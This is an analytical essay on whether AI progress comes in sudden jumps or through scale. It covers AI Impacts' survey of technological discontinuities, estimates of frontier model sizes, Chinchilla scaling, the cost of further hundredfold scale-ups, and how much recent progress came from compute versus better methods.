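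Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Attention, which lets a network draw directly on whichever words are relevant, was already about three years old, but the transformer was new in relying on it entirely. Earlier networks read a text one word after another, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes it much easier to spread training over many chips. The first transformer beat the previous best score for English-to-German translation by more than two BLEU points. On Penn Treebank, however, scores improved at roughly the same rate before and after the transformer appeared.

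The transformer's main contribution was a design that kept improving with size, and OpenAI could take the hundredfold step to GPT-3 because that design already existed. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that insight comes first, but it doesn't show that transformative AI requires another such insight.

The next decisive insight may not have to come from a person. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, an entry in a personal wiki on AI safety, points out that evolution found whatever makes humans intelligent by blind search, so the procedure that trains neural networks might find it too. Training larger models would then be a way to look for the insight. The entry also notes that progress could stay gradual even after a decisive discovery, if nobody had enough hardware to run the result cheaply.

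### Are such cases rare?

Christiano replied that breakthroughs are weak at first and also attract few people until they become important. He thought that most technologies of the last few hundred years had developed gradually, including computers, aeroplanes, cars and solar panels. He asked for examples, other than nuclear weapons, of the kind of jump Yudkowsky expected in AI. Yudkowsky answered that he could just as easily point to the Wright Flyer.

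Yudkowsky also compared the decisive AI to a system that only starts working once its makers hear about a trick such as batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he did not expect it at the frontier, where developers have already used the easy improvements. He added that new ideas in deep learning increasingly have the same effect as a modest increase in model size.

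AI Impacts' survey is the most systematic test of the claim that jumps are rare. The group gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, many from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, and completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends (AI Impacts, 2019).

The researchers measured each jump by how many years it was ahead of the previous trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800. Gaining 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged the new point to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

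They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events:

| Event | Size of jump (years of earlier progress) | What contributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | over 1,000 | A far taller stone structure |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1850s | about 400 | A ship about five times as heavy as any before |
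| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | A technology already in use on land |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | Another attempt after the first cable failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | Probably an unusual military demand for range |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | Aircraft range passing the width of the ocean |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | over 100 | A valuable crossing and a new theory of bridge design |
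| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 | New physics and very heavy spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 | Rocket range passing the width of the ocean |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | 140 | A surprising new class of materials |

Nuclear weapons and the superconductor clearly followed from recent scientific discoveries, and the bridge depended partly on a new theory. The pyramid and the *Great Eastern* were mainly very large. So enlargement can produce a jump too, though such a jump may not be worth much. The ship's owners never filled its holds, ran it at a loss for years and finally sold it. Grace leaves open whether jumps come more often from insights than from pushing known methods further.

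The survey also shows that important ideas don't always produce a jump. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in deaths from syphilis. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, and this faster growth may matter more than any single jump. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that convinced many researchers of the value of deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of its trend, although that trend was based on only two years of competition results.

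### How far the survey supports Christiano

AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, yet 26 of the 38 had no large, robust one. Since an arbitrary set of trends should contain fewer, it treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are. This favours Christiano's view, but calling the jumps rare would be too strong, because they made up about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. Grace concluded that they were more common than she had previously thought.

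*A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those were large and robust by a stricter standard, as its author supposes at one point, the share would be 8%, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. The gap shows how much the answer depends on which cases people examine and how strictly they judge them.

Christiano's claim about investment has some indirect support. Jumps were most common in features of a product that are not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Sixteen trends of that kind had 4.6 jumps each on average, while the other 22 had 0.7. Six trends that roughly measured how well a product did its job had only two jumps between them, neither large. We would expect this pattern if people had already taken the easy gains in what they cared about most. However, Grace did not test the idea directly, and nuclear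 weapons are a serious exception, because they brought the largest jump in the history of explosives while governments were spending heavily on explosives.

The survey's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more. Go would have been a more demanding test. According to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts had called recent Go programs, adjusted for hardware, a particularly important case to check, but the completed case studies don't include Go. Christiano's final guess of ten years would put Go at the survey's minimum for a jump.

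### Choosing the comparison

Alexander complains that both men were playing "reference class tennis", or trading analogies. One side expects AI to be slow because it is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, and the other expects it to be fast because it is an invention like the nuclear bomb. He parodies this by arguing that AI will be slow because it will sit in a hard metal case, like a turtle. There are so many possible comparisons that anyone can find one to support the conclusion they want.

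The same case can support both sides. Alexander lists ships among Christiano's examples of smooth progress. AI Impacts found eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 when it assumed linear or exponential progress. When the researchers instead fitted a curve that kept accelerating, all eleven disappeared, and the *Great Eastern*'s lead over the trend shrank from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

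Historical comparisons can refute sweeping claims. The Chicago pile disproves the claim that a small addition never has a huge effect, and Langley's aircraft disproves the claim that a design which works at one size will work at another. The survey also gives a rough idea of how often large jumps occur. But history cannot show which past invention AI resembles, because that depends on whether current designs lack something essential, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion in 2013. He listed many of the same analogies, found that they contradicted one another, and argued for reasoning about how AI works instead. Christiano's remark that new ideas increasingly bring about the same improvement as a modest increase in size is more useful than another analogy, because researchers can test it by training models with and without each idea.

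## Did models keep growing a hundredfold, and could they?

The hundredfold argument fails if developers cannot keep making models a hundredfold larger each generation. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, so the next step would be a model with 17.5 trillion and the one after that 1,750 trillion. At two or three years per step, the first should have arrived by 2023 and the second by 2026. No major developer has disclosed a language model with even 17.5 trillion parameters.

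### How large are the models?

GPT-4 was the first model whose parameter count OpenAI kept secret, as The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* points out. Most leading companies now do the same, so outsiders have to estimate model sizes. One approach uses price and speed, because a smaller model needs less computation per token and so runs faster and more cheaply. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, noted that OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 but $10 for GPT-4o, which was also much faster. He concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size.

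Another way to estimate a model's size is to test how much it knows. Nobody can use reasoning to work out the year a minor museum opened, so a model that answers correctly without looking it up must have stored the fact, and storage takes parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Among 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Li then used that relationship to estimate the undisclosed sizes of other models from their scores.

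Many recent models have two parameter counts, total and active. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a small routing component chooses a few of the network's many alternative blocks, called experts, to process each token. The total count covers every expert, while the active count covers only the part of the network that runs on a given token. Thompson (2026), who catalogues more than 800 models, lists both counts where he can. He also records a statement by Elon Musk, the head of xAI, about the size of the company's Grok models.

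| Model | Year | Parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 1.8 trillion | Widely reported, unconfirmed |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | Erdil's estimate, possibly off by a factor of two |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | Erdil's guess |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | unknown | Price and training compute suggest a large model |
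| Grok-3 and Grok-4 | 2025 | 3 trillion | Musk's statement, November 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | about 2 trillion (0.6 to 6.3) | Li's estimate; Thompson gives 3 trillion |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 1 trillion, 32 billion active | Open model |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active | Open model |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | about 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) | Li's estimate |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | about 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2) | Li's estimate |
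| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | unknown | A circulating figure of 10 trillion is unconfirmed |
| Grok-5 | no release listed | 6 trillion | Musk's statement, November 2025 |

The largest size a company has stated, 6 trillion parameters for Grok-5, is 34 times GPT-3's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion parameters on each token, less than a third as many as GPT-3 used in 2020.

Estimates of a model's size based on its knowledge need caution. The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a re-analysis, found that the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that different scoring choices gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and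 that the method could not yet reliably estimate undisclosed model sizes. The revised version dropped many faulty questions and reports ranges, but those ranges reflect scatter around one fitted line. The choice of scoring rule can still change an estimate two- or threefold.

Refusals distort the results too. Without extended reasoning, the method estimates that successive versions of Claude Opus from 4.5 to 4.8 have 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters, respectively. Li attributes the fall to later versions declining to answer more often. But the method's estimates for Grok-3 and Grok-4, about 2 trillion each, are reasonably close to Musk's figure of 3 trillion.

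*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses a more conservative test. It had models supply the next word in passages from 37 widely copied texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and derived minimum sizes from their accuracy. By this method, Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 have at least 111 billion each. These minimums can be far below a model's true size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, also came out at 111 billion. Size is also only part of what determines recall. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), model size and the amount of training text on a topic together explained about 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models.

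Even the upper end of Li's range for GPT-5.5 Pro, the highest in the revised table, is 17.1 trillion parameters, just short of one hundredfold step. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro might be an exception, because variants of Li's original analysis put it anywhere from 6.4 to about 163 trillion. The revised version leaves it out because Li had used that model to sort the questions by difficulty, which inflates its score. Apart from that doubtful case, the published evidence suggests that total parameters grew perhaps 10 to 35 times in six years.

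### More text instead of more parameters

Parameter counts stopped growing so fast partly because developers had been using their compute inefficiently. Kaplan's scaling laws implied that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times.

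The DeepMind team trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they held compute fixed and varied model size. A model that was too small could not learn enough from the text, and one that was too large saw too little text, so the loss was lowest in between. They then measured how the best size changed as compute increased. Two other methods gave similar results.

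"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes part of its disagreement with Kaplan to the schedule used in training. Training software adjusts a model's parameters in large steps at first and smaller ones later. Kaplan's group used the same long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, before the steps had become small. Those losses were higher than they would have been in a shorter run that completed its own schedule, which distorted the comparison between increasing model size and adding training text.

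DeepMind tested the conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU knowledge tests, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and averaged 65.1% on 62 BIG-bench tasks, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. It also beat a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on most of the tests they shared. Because Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, it also needed less compute to run.

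Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

The first term is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. The second is the penalty for having only *N* parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only *D* tokens. For GPT-3's size and training text, the penalties are about 0.06 and 0.25. A hundred times more parameters would lower GPT-3's loss from 2.00 to 1.95. A hundred times more text would take the same amount of compute and lower it to 1.82. (These losses are not comparable with Kaplan's, because the text was different.) By this formula, repeating the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in parameters alone would have been a poor use of money.

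The constants are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported, and Hoffmann's team had only two comparable models at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla. But the advice to use more text doesn't depend on the exact constants, because three methods and Chinchilla's own results support it.

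### The cost of serving users

Developers soon made models even smaller than Chinchilla's rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the rule, roughly 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss for a fixed *training* budget. The rule does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards.

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about 2, so generating three times as many tokens as the model trained on uses as much compute as training did. A 175-billion-parameter model trained by Chinchilla's rule reaches that point after generating about 10.5 trillion tokens. A company that expects heavy use therefore does better to train a smaller model for longer, which reduces the compute needed for every answer. In an extreme case from Thompson's catalogue, a small 2026 model had 80,000 training tokens per parameter, compared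 with 1.7 for GPT-3.

Erdil thinks demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 caught companies by surprise and pushed them in this direction. He also points to models that reason at length before answering. If a model writes ten hidden tokens for every token the user sees, the cost and speed of each token matter far more than when the model only had to write as fast as a person reads.

*Distillation* improves small models. A developer first trains a large model, then trains a smaller one on its outputs or internal probabilities, so that users don't have to pay to run the large one. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably both been made this way. He seems to have been wrong about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published his article, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as denying that any larger or more expensive model was involved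 in training it.

Erdil estimated that companies could already serve a model with 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens per second, for about $3,000 per million output tokens. At 15 tokens per second, a million tokens take about 18.5 hours, so the model would cost roughly $160 an hour. He noted that this is close to the cost of hiring a person. He expected models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters to serve most customers better by reasoning for longer.

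### What another hundredfold step would take

Under Chinchilla's rule, making a model a hundred times larger takes much more compute than it seemed to in 2020. Kaplan's allocation called for a model that much larger after a roughly 550-fold increase in compute. If training text has to grow as fast as the model, the increase is 100 × 100, or 10,000-fold.

The calculation uses 20 tokens per parameter and the usual estimate of training compute, 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. A model of GPT-3's size needs 3.5 trillion tokens and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is twelve times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3, which it trained on only 300 billion tokens. The table below converts compute to dollars using Erdil's figure of $3 an hour for an Nvidia H200 chip and assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second,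 about 40% of its maximum.

| Model | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion parameters | 3.5 trillion | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | about $8 million |
| 17.5 trillion | 350 trillion | 3.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> | about $77 billion |
| 17.5 trillion, 1 in 32 active | about 130 trillion | 4.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | about $900 million |
| 1,750 trillion | 35,000 trillion | 3.7 × 10<sup>32</sup> | about $770 trillion |

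If the 17.5-trillion-parameter model used all its parameters on every token, text would be a serious obstacle. The model would need the entire usable stock of public human-written text, which Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 33 trillion tokens, according to Thompson. Developers can repeat text or have models write more of it, and Erdil notes that generating good synthetic text is a way to use more compute without making the model larger. But Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, has named the supply of data as a key constraint.

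Chips and power would be no easier to supply. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the larger model would need 1,750 times as much. Even with H100 chips, which are about three times as good, it would take some 15 million chips running for three months. At roughly a kilowatt each, they would draw about 15 gigawatts. A commenter on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* expects training systems of 5 gigawatts between 2028 and 2030. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a run of this size may become possible in the 2030s, but it was never feasible on Alexander's schedule of one step every few years.

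The main difficulty is the pace. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that multiplying *compute* by a hundred every two years was unrealistic, but that doing it every three years, with about fivefold annual growth, might be feasible. At fivefold growth a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years. Reaching it in three years would require compute to grow more than twentyfold a year.

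The second step is not feasible. It would cost $770 trillion, several times the world's yearly output, and would need about a hundred times more text than Villalobos and colleagues think exists. Cheaper chips could not plausibly close gaps that large within a few years.

The first step takes much less compute if the model is sparse. If a model has 17.5 trillion parameters in total but runs only one in 32 of them on each token, about 547 billion are active, and compute depends on that smaller number. Sparse models do need more text per active parameter. The same comment tentatively suggests 240 tokens per active parameter at this sparsity, and the table uses that figure. The resulting 4.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, which xAI released in early 2025. So a company could probably build a model a hundred times GPT-3's size, if size means total parameters.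 Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of about 125 H200 chips, so the model would be awkward but not impossible to serve.

That would probably not be the step Alexander imagined. Li found that total parameters predict a sparse model's factual knowledge better than active parameters do, so the model might store far more facts than GPT-3. But it would use only about three times as much computation per token as GPT-3. According to the comment, this kind of sparsity roughly doubles what a given amount of compute achieves, which is useful but far less than a hundredfold gain.

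### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Training compute kept growing quickly after growth in parameter counts slowed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, and that Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, used about 1,500 times as much as GPT-3. From GPT-3 to Grok-3, compute grew slightly less than fivefold a year. People who say that each GPT generation was a hundred times larger than the last often mean compute, and by that measure GPT-4 came close to a hundredfold increase.

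OpenAI's next attempt to scale up pretraining was GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, records Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster of chips had enough computing power, so OpenAI had to train it across several. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input as it did for GPT-4o and ten times as much for output. Many people were disappointed. You believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

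*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* argues that GPT-4.5 did as well as anyone should have expected. Meta had released eight Llama 3 models in 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, and their scores show how much extra pretraining compute usually helps. Extending that trend to ten times GPT-4's compute gives roughly GPT-4.5's scores, or slightly lower ones. But the factor of ten is uncertain. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* also gives about tenfold, while Epoch AI's table has GPT-4.5 at only three times GPT-4's compute, and the comment quoted above implies 14 to 29 times. GPT-4.5 did better than the trend if Epoch AI is right, but may have done worse if the comment is.

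In either case, disappointment with it is weak evidence about what a hundredfold increase in model size would bring, because by Chinchilla's rule ten times the compute supports a model only about three times as large.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and broke the pattern. A hundredfold increase in compute with each numbered release would have required about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for GPT-5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5. OpenAI took a smaller model and concentrated on *post-training*, the further training a model receives after pretraining. Much of this taught the model to reason through problems before answering, which for a time brought gains similar to those from more pretraining with a tiny fraction of the compute. GPT-5 was also a family of models with a component that chose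 between them for each request, so no single parameter count describes it.

Chips were also scarce. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would need at least 200,000, probably more. Setting aside half the company's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", he said, because OpenAI also needed them to serve users and run experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that experiments, rather than serving users or final training runs, used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

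GPT-5 therefore shows that OpenAI had found a better use for its chips in 2025, but not that larger models had stopped improving, since nobody outside the company has seen what 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of pretraining would have produced. Grok-4 provides a partial check, because xAI pretrained it on a very large scale and evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result". Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the better methods its rivals had developed, so Grok-4 doesn't isolate the effect of scale either.

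### Did very large pretraining return in 2026?

The savings that had made smaller models attractive were partly temporary. The switch to Chinchilla's rule could happen only once, and Epoch AI's researchers doubted that post-training could keep growing at its 2025 pace for much more than a year. In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

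Some recent releases suggest a return to larger models. Li estimates that the releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 had roughly 0.6 to 1.1 trillion parameters and that GPT-5.5 had 4.7 trillion. Li interprets this as a real increase in scale, and a separate comparison of the models' knowledge and errors suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 from scratch. Anthropic priced Claude Mythos Preview at five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. The higher price could reflect a much larger model, but Anthropic could also have charged more because it had few chips to spare and little competition.

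None of this amounts to a hundredfold step. An increase from 2 trillion to 4.7 trillion parameters between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is a factor of 2.4, well within the error of the method. You's forecast did not include a pretraining run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP before 2027. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only in September 2026, too late for Li's estimates to cover it. Even good public estimates may not settle whether models grew a hundredfold. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that a figure graded "speculative" in Epoch AI's data could be 31 times too high or too low.

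### Was there an overhang?

Two years before Alexander's essay, Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) argued that a far larger model could arrive almost at once. Jones used *overhang* to mean a period in which people could already build transformative AI but haven't realized it. He feared that GPT-3 would end such a period by prompting Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects a hundred times larger within months.

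His case was mainly about money. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in compute, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. He thought they could afford a billion dollars for a model 100 times larger, and that budgets could support an increase of up to 1,000 times in the very near term. One commenter asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, had not already done this. Another answered that its researchers didn't believe scaling would work.

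Models grew as much as Jones predicted, but more slowly. In compute, which his costs measured, GPT-4 came within reach of the hundredfold mark after almost three years, and Grok-3 passed the thousandfold mark after almost five. Jones had listed some of the reasons for delay. GPT-3 needed chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so several companies each trying to build a model a hundred times larger could have exhausted the supply. He also warned that connecting 500,000 chips might be far harder than connecting 500.

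He was less accurate about the cost of serving users. He calculated that scaling GPT-3 up 1,000 times would raise the price of its output to about $2 a page. That was still cheap compared with human work, so he doubted that it would hold anyone back. In Erdil's account, this cost became one of the main reasons companies made their models smaller. Even a low price per page adds up to a large expense when millions of people use the model every day and it writes several hidden pages for each one they read.

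Jones's calculation also did not account for Chinchilla. He assumed that a 1,000-fold scale-up would need about 10 trillion tokens, and open models have since been trained on three times that many. As the table above shows, his billion-dollar budget now pays for 17.5 trillion parameters only if most of them are inactive for any given token.

Jones expected investment to slow to an ordinary pace if a thousandfold increase did not produce an obvious rival to human workers. Grok-3 exceeded that increase without being such a rival, but spending accelerated. Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in 2025, and OpenAI has signed agreements that could cost it more than $1 trillion.

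## How much of the progress since GPT-3 came from scale?

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3, although they did not grow a hundredfold with each generation. GPT-5 scores well above GPT-4.5 on most tests even though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it, so something besides scale must have contributed. If that contribution was small, the obvious way to continue would be to keep making models larger. If it was large, Yudkowsky's objection is stronger, though many small improvements would support it less than one decisive discovery would.

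### Measuring a method in units of compute

Researchers usually measure a better method by how much extra compute the old method would need to match it. Suppose a model trained by the old method scores 40 points with one unit of compute and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase. A model trained by a new method scores 50 with one unit. The old method would need ten units to score 50, so the new method is worth a tenfold increase in compute. If the new method also gains 10 points per tenfold increase, a developer who adopts it and uses 100 units gets a score of 70. Compute accounts for 20 of the 30 points gained over the original model, and the method for 10.

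OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and does much better on the MMLU knowledge tests. It has about 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth as many as GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates from the MMLU scores of GPT models that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year. At that rate, it would fall between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold over five years.

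Estimates of scale's share vary widely, but when two models are trained with equal compute, scale cannot directly explain why one is better. It may still have contributed indirectly, if the better model was distilled from larger ones.

### Scale did most of the work up to GPT-3

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, training texts and scores on Penn Treebank or a similar collection, WikiText. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token becomes more effective every year:

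*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* × *e*<sup>*g*(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>

Here *N* is the actual number of parameters, *Y* is the year, *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a reference year and *g* is the yearly rate of improvement. The formula has a similar term for training text. The fitted rates imply that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell 2.7-fold each year, halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

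Between 2014 and 2023, such improvements had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, growth in compute made up 58% of the combined gain (6 of 10.3 factors of ten).

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement from one particular model to another. They used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. From a 2018 transformer to GPT-3, they attribute 57% of the improvement to more parameters, 36% to more text and 7% to better methods and data. Across all their comparisons, scale accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement.

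These figures depend heavily on statistical estimation, because compute and methods improved together. The laboratories with the most chips often had the best researchers too, so a trend fitted to published models can attribute the effect of better researchers to more chips, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress in methods by about a factor of ten. The 22,000-fold efficiency gain is also an extrapolation from yearly rates, and Ho's group did not find a gain that large between any two models in their data.

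### Methods that need scale to pay off

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by training old and new designs side by side. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with small models of up to 29 million parameters. They removed the improvements made since the first transformers and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold at small scale. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7-fold, but the improvements partly did the same job.

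Unlike the small changes, the transformer gave a larger advantage at larger scale. Gundlach's group compared it with the LSTM, the leading earlier design for language. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the two curves, they estimate a gap of about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023, even for an early transformer trained by Kaplan's rule.

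The widening gap favours Yudkowsky over Christiano, who had guessed that the older design would lag only about threefold. The experiment is not an exact test of that guess, because Christiano assumed the older design would keep getting small fixes and the LSTM in the experiment had none.

By this estimate, changes in method from 2012 to 2023 were worth a 3,360-fold increase in compute at the largest scales. On a log scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and the switch from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's. The switch alone was worth a factor of 3.7. Both changes help more as compute grows, so a developer with little compute would have seen a total gain of less than a hundredfold.

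GPT-3 was already a transformer, however, so the transformer, the largest item on the list, cannot explain any later progress. The other items gave a gain of about tenfold by 2023, part of which also predates GPT-3. Compute grew about 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so if these figures are roughly right, scale was still the larger contributor to pretraining progress over that step.

The weak point is again extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the conclusions apply. Gundlach's group found that the two large changes still account for most of the gain even if the measured difference between the curves is 25% too large or too small, but this does not show that the curves stay straight across those five orders of magnitude.

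They also did not test better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with each combination of publicly known methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, six years of better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and six years of better model design improved them as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Changing both together was equivalent to increasing compute about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would suggest.

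Their largest models used about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Patel and Han think careful filtering of text may matter less for large models, which have room to store mediocre material along with the good. They also think model design mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable by keeping long training runs stable and fitting huge models into memory. Experiments on small models cannot detect that benefit, because small models rarely become unstable in training or run out of memory.

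### Why the estimates range from twofold to sixtyfold a year

Loss on a fixed text is a poor measure of recent models, because developers train them to solve problems as well as predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, and a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. GPT-4 has a capability score of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

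They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute raises capability when the method stays the same. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, better methods added a further 0.297 a year. Matching a year's gain from better methods with compute alone would require multiplying compute by *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

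Under Chinchilla's rule, a hundredfold step takes 10,000 times as much compute, which by the same figures would add 0.168 × ln(10,000), or 1.55. That is about one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Methods improving sixfold a year would add as much in just over five years. This calculation extrapolates a trend from the Llama models far beyond their range, but it suggests that a hundredfold step would be a large improvement, similar in kind to earlier ones.

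Leading models gained about 0.55 a year in total, so methods would account for roughly half of recent progress. Ho's group estimated that methods contributed between 0.1 and 0.5 a year, so their share could be anywhere from 18% to 91%. The three Llama families alone give yearly efficiency gains of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold.

Some much higher estimates measure something different. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates how quickly other developers can reproduce an ability once somebody has demonstrated it. It tracks the smallest amount of compute that had reached each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. That amount fell 60-fold per year by a weighted average of the trends, and 16-fold by the median.

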